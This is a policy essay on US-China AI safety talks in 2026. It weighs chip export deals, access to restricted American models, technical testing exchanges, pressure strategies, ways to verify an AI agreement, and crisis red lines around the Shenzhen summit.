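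Trading chips for safety would also add to the danger Washington wants to reduce, because more chips would help Chinese companies build more capable models. Sheehan suggests that a safety technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. A large shipment of chips would probably fail that test, because it would certainly add capability, while any added safety would depend on Chinese companies' effort.

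It would also be hard to undo, so Washington would need to be fairly sure that China would comply, more than 75% sure in the earlier invented example. Compliance with the existing conditions is not encouraging. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. Checking whether a chip's owner tests models properly is much harder than checking who has the chip.

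These objections are strongest against selling large numbers of advanced chips in return for broad promises. Most of them would not rule out a short-term licence to rent computing power in return for tests that outsiders can repeat. But such a licence would be worth much less to China, so the US could get only a modest safety measure in return.

### Does Beijing still want American chips?

Offering chips is useful only if Beijing wants them, and its treatment of the H200 suggests it may not. James concluded in August that the chips had arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese manufacturers already dominated the market. ORF Middle East noted in May that Huawei's Ascend chips were gaining ground and that developers such as DeepSeek were turning to Chinese suppliers.

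Prices and orders suggest that Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Some of those orders may not be filled, and unofficial prices are high partly because supply is so small, but sellers could not charge three times as much if Chinese companies had no use for the chips.

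Chinese companies want computing power this year, but officials also have to consider what happens if Washington reverses its policy, as it did on the H20 in April 2025 and again in July. Permission to buy H200s has therefore lost much of its value as an offer to Xi, who has had that permission for a year and barely used it.

The US could instead offer not to tighten export controls further. Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", which she called very important for the country. Such a promise would protect the rentals and purchases that Chinese companies depend on, without requiring Beijing to approve any imports. Washington would also give up less than it would by shipping Blackwells, because it could end the promise if China broke its side of the deal.

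Beijing's reluctance could also be a tactic. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, and within months Trump offered the much better H200. If Xi concluded that refusing a chip brings a better one, he would have good reason to leave the H200s in Hong Kong. But Huang's lobbying in Washington explains Trump's offer at least as well as China's refusal does.

### Access to American models

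Washington could also offer access to restricted American models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. By July it had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

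The company no longer makes such decisions alone. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to both models. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The government can therefore control foreign access to a model much as it controls chip exports, and could in principle license access for a Chinese customer.

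Offering China access to a model has advantages over offering chips. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can see what customers ask and cut them off at once. Washington could limit access to a few defenders, such as the people who protect China's hospitals or power grid. That access would itself improve safety, and it would address Beijing's fear of being shut out.

It has serious drawbacks too. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of distillation, and official access would give them more answers to copy. Beijing would have to let an American company's model examine the software that runs its infrastructure, which its security services would surely object to. Triolo, who favours including China in some defensive arrangements, calls access for Chinese institutions "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander want it kept off the agenda.

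Offering China software fixes would be more realistic than offering it Mythos. When an American company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, Chinese users can install the same update as everyone else. Washington could also provide private warnings about flaws in software that is common in China but rare elsewhere. Intelligence agencies would probably object, because unfixed flaws in a rival's networks are useful to them. American officials would also worry about what happened to the warnings, because China has required companies since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days.

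## Should AI safety be kept out of the bargaining?

Most American experts who have written plans for the AI dialogue want to keep chips off its agenda. They disagree about what officials should try to achieve and whether Washington should tighten export controls during the talks. Their proposals range from holding technical exchanges without negotiating to pressuring China until it accepts limits on its AI.

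### A technical exchange without negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from government agencies in both countries meet regularly to address the dangers of AI as technical problems. The talks would start with models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose defective code or bad advice could damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would explain how they test for these dangers and what they do about them, such as confining a model to a secure environment. Neither delegation would ask for anything in return, so trade negotiators would have nothing to bargain over.

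MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, find a precedent for AI talks in the Cold War, when American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. They admit that the comparison isn't exact. One difference is that the Cold War work served arms control, while they don't want the AI talks to aim at a treaty or even at shared norms.

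Singer would begin with tests for the most extreme risks. He compares them to crash tests for cars, but points out that developers keep updating a model after its release and users keep finding new abilities in it. Neither country has settled on standard tests, so each could save the other some work. In a session on red teaming, an American tester could explain how many people tried to make a model misbehave, how long they had and what result would have delayed its release. None of this would reveal the prompts, which Singer would keep secret.

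The plan depends on who attends, and MacCarthy and Schonander feared a repeat of the mismatch in Geneva. In July they reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the first new meeting. They wanted Washington to send an official of equal rank along with its testers. Beijing instead sent He Lifeng, its chief trade negotiator.

The plan is weakest on open models. Users who download one can remove its safeguards, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. Yet they oppose pressing China to restrict such releases. Under their plan, if a test showed that a forthcoming Chinese model could help someone design a pathogen, the Americans could present the evidence but could not bargain for a delay.

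Those who want AI safety kept out of the bargaining could reply that Beijing would resist the pressure anyway. They could add that a Chinese regulator who saw the evidence would have his own reasons to act, since a pathogen could spread to China. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the specialists work together on safeguards for open models, but they call such safeguards an unsolved problem, so the proposal would not help with the next release.

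### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel", and MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the term for theirs. Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other did, because it thought this necessary for its own security. The two governments would also share some of their methods.

Sheehan thinks the talks should also let each government see how the other handles the dangers of AI. Otherwise, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival is ignoring safety in a reckless race. Chinese officials could explain their compulsory registration and testing, which Sheehan says did not slow innovation dramatically. The Americans could describe their research on the safety of frontier models, which has a longer history than China's.

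None of this requires trust. A Chinese official can say he takes a risk "very seriously" without having thought about it, but Sheehan thinks a long discussion often reveals whether the other side has really thought about the problem. The Americans would still have to judge whether China had an interest in acting on what it knew.

Sheehan would decide what to share by comparing how much a technique adds to safety with how much it adds to capability. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sharing it would reduce the United States' lead very little. If AI capability doubles every four months, as McGuire estimates, a 2% gain in capability equals about three and a half days of progress, while a 25% gain equals more than five weeks.

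But nobody can measure safety on a single scale, so officials would seldom have two such percentages to compare. Sheehan also concedes that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. A good test of whether a model can discover new pathogens, for instance, might help someone train a model to do so. Where the details are too dangerous to share, he would have officials discuss only their general approach to testing.

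A more basic problem is that some safety measures are worth taking only if both countries take them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure costs each country $3 billion and prevents $2 billion of harm at home and another $2 billion abroad. A country that acts alone spends $3 billion to save itself $2 billion, so it won't act. If both act, each spends $3 billion and avoids $4 billion of harm. Safety in parallel can't produce this outcome, because it rules out making one country's action conditional on the other's.

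Sheehan could answer that governments don't yet know the true numbers. If Chinese officials learned from the talks that the harm at home would be 4 rather than 2, they would act without any promise from Washington. He also thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible now, and he admits his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

### Pressure first

McGuire also wants talks about safety alone, but he doesn't expect them to achieve much yet. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI models, and will reject any real limit while it thinks it can catch up. He adds that leading thinkers in China's armed forces see arms control as a "struggle" by which the strongest countries try to stay ahead. Some believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

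McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope it behaved well, or wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks both would risk American security. He prefers a "maximum pressure" campaign, in which the United States would close every gap in its export controls and widen its lead until China felt threatened by American AI. Beijing would then have a reason to accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones. Until then, American officials at the talks would get to know their Chinese counterparts, explain the dangers and refuse to discuss chips.

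Washington seems unlikely to accept even modest limits once it is far ahead in AI. Trump already describes AI as a winner-take-all race, and he would have less reason to hold American companies back if they led by two years rather than a few months. Nuclear history offers mixed evidence. The first limits on long-range missiles came after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up, but the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two countries agreed to the test ban in 1963.

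Even if China never signed anything, pressure would help by extending the American lead. When a new American model found flaws, American companies and banks would have more time to fix them before a Chinese model could find them too.

### How far behind is China?

McGuire wrote in May 2026 that China was eight months behind. Nobody can measure the gap directly, so each estimate depends on what the researchers compare. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In January 2026 it found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

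The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, wherever their developers were based. Most leading Chinese models are open, but this gap is only a rough guide to China's position. Both estimates are older than McGuire's and were made before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't show whether the gap has changed since.

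Bessent's estimate of three to six months is lower. Stanford found a gap of only 2.7% on Arena, but Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and a model can write answers people like without being good at finding software flaws. McGuire's eight months is therefore plausible, though toward the high end of these estimates.

His other figure is a forecast that much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He also says that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK institute found a similar rate for the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, models with an eight-month lead can handle tasks about four times as long as their rivals can. An 18-month lead would make that about 23 times, and a 24-month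 lead 64 times.

Such a lead would take a long time to build. Even if Chinese companies made no progress, the gap could grow by only one month each month, so it would take ten months to go from eight months to 18, and 16 months to reach 24. If they advanced at half the speed at which American companies had covered the same ground, it would take 20 months to reach 18 and 32 months to reach 24. At that pace, if the gap was still eight months at the time of the November 2026 chip rule, China would be 24 months behind in July 2029, after Trump has left office.

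Pressure may also have come too late to keep abilities like those of Mythos out of China. McGuire himself estimates that by mid-November Chinese developers had reached the level American developers were at in mid-March, about three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Chinese developers may be further behind in hacking than in other skills, but tighter controls are more likely to delay later, more dangerous models than a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

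### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

McGuire says an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify, but his argument for pressure partly contradicts this. He expects China would keep an agreement with a much stronger United States because it would "fear detection and reprisal". If Washington could detect cheating, verification would not be impossible. He may mean only that nobody could verify an agreement under present conditions, which is easier to defend.

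Much depends on what the two governments promise. Training a very large model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent ways to check on such training. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

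Having several methods helps because a cheat must escape all of them. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one of the six would catch it more than 98% of the time. In practice, a government could defeat several at once. For example, staffing a secret data centre with loyal officers might defeat all three methods that depend on people.

According to the same research, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies, so McGuire is right that Washington could not rely on them today. Scher and Thiergart propose sending inspectors instead, but neither president has shown any sign of letting foreigners into his country's data centres.

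Other promises, such as one to test models thoroughly, are harder to check than a limit on training. An army could show foreign visitors a weapon that waits for a human order, then change the software after they left. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

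Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem after signing a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the results helped settle the argument.

American and Chinese specialists could try something comparable with AI. They might attach a monitoring device to an ordinary data centre in each country and see whether it could detect a large training run without revealing the owner's secrets. Neither government would have to limit anything first. The experiment would suit the kind of exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose and would test McGuire's claim directly.

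His objection also does not apply to exchanging testing methods. A government that learns a useful test benefits from using it at home, even if its rival ignores everything it hears.

### Crisis management and red lines

Triolo wants the dialogue to do more than exchange methods. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he proposes that it also set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines (acts that a government declares it will not tolerate) for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and misuse by non-state actors.

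Triolo sees this as an alternative to McGuire's pressure. In the DigiChina forum, he argued that concern about Mythos should lead to crisis channels and cooperation on defence rather than only to more export controls. He called escalating to de-escalate a "dead end", because each new control invites retaliation that also hurts companies and allies. He also rejected the assumption that the United States could quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

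Officials would need to bring experts in cyber operations and intelligence, as well as people from the AI laboratories. They could work through specific cases, such as an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers. They would have to decide whether the country the agent came from must give a warning, whom it should call and how soon. They could then ask what would change if the same agent had entered a nuclear early-warning system.

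MacCarthy and Schonander think trust is too low for the next phase of talks to set red lines. Washington, for example, accuses Chinese companies of copying American models and Beijing denies it, so talks on a red line against model theft would start with a dispute over whether China had already crossed it. A published line can also lead a rival to think that anything short of it is safe. In a speech in January 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the area he said American forces would defend. North Korea invaded that June, and historians still disagree about whether the speech encouraged the invasion.

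Triolo's supporters can reply that the two governments have already gone further than a technical exchange. They agreed in September to set up an incident channel, which can't work well unless officials have some idea of what deserves a warning. The governments could begin with acts that neither would expect to gain from, such as interference with nuclear warning systems, and leave theft for later. Each could also state its own red lines without asking the other to endorse them.

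The present arrangement somewhat supports Triolo's case for a proper crisis system. In mid-November, the incident channel was still not open and the two governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. If an AI agent caused serious damage under this arrangement, the response would depend largely on whether one of those officials could reach another and whether either understood what had happened.

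### What happened in Shenzhen

The plans for November were closest to the two modest proposals, since Bessent's agenda included the testing methods Singer would begin with. According to Head Topics, three people briefed on the preparations told reporters that officials had also planned discussions around the Shenzhen summit on preventing misuse. No working session has been confirmed, so the agenda shows only that both governments were willing to plan an exchange.

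The chip rule of 16 November was a better test of whether pressure ends talks. Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had pushed for it despite resistance from the Commerce Department, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. McGuire called it "the first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in the controls in 18 months.

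Chinese companies expected the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when his company could train its next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi still met Trump and raised AI safety.

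Tighter controls don't automatically stop the two presidents from talking about AI. McGuire had in effect told MacCarthy and Schonander's readers that Washington could tighten controls and hold talks at the same time, and he was right on this narrow point.

The test was too easy to show much more, however. Hindustan Times reported that American officials had expected Beijing to delay any response until Trump left. Xi was also hosting the APEC summit and had trade to discuss, so he had strong reasons not to cancel. He may not have been surprised, since Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before they meet, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

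Beijing would lose much less by giving up technical talks, like the climate talks it suspended in 2022, than by giving up a summit. Chinese officials could halt the AI dialogue by not agreeing on a date, and outsiders might not notice for months.

Beijing may also respond to the chip rule later. On 30 November it announced that exporters of its most advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* described this as a tit-for-tat move after Washington restricted some foreign robots in July. If so, Beijing took about four months to respond, and its silence in the two weeks after the chip rule is weak evidence that it won't retaliate.

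Events in Shenzhen also did not test McGuire's larger claim that pressure will persuade China to accept limits. Xi offered no limits in his public appeal for coordination on AI. The Straits Times reported that Beijing was keeping close to Trump because it hoped he would prevent further controls. Pressure may therefore make Chinese officials more eager to talk, but about chips, which McGuire wants to exclude from the bargaining.

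The rule was also only part of what McGuire had asked for. After the summit, Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports to China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That leaves in place the H200 licences, which McGuire would count among the gaps to close.

### One official with two jobs

Keeping chips out of the AI talks is harder because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI, and because Bessent's department helped write the chip rule. According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry also intends to follow up on the September round within its trade consultations.

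The two sides kept the subjects apart in New York. By Greer's account, they left out controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. Officials can evidently keep a subject out of talks for a day, even when the person responsible for it is sitting across the table.

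But if Bessent asks how Chinese companies test their models, He Lifeng may wonder whether the answer will help the Treasury draft its next restriction. Bessent may be tempted to drop an awkward safety question when he needs China to buy soybeans. This kind of bargaining could happen without either man mentioning a trade, and it would not appear in any published text.

There are still good reasons to keep Bessent in charge. Unlike a specialist who tests models, he can order a ministry to answer the phone and promise Beijing that a new tariff has nothing to do with something said in the AI talks. He is more credible on both because he knows the trade negotiations. He also has regular access to Trump, and no American promise would last long without Trump's support.

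MacCarthy and Schonander recommend what is probably the sensible arrangement, in which senior officials give the talks authority and technical experts do the work. Bessent and He could open the dialogue, then leave the sessions to experts who test models. The experts could meet on different dates from the trade rounds, and the two governments could agree to continue these meetings even if the trade truce lapses on 10 January. A session held during a tariff dispute would show that the AI talks are separate from trade much more convincingly than Greer's assurance about one Sunday in New York.
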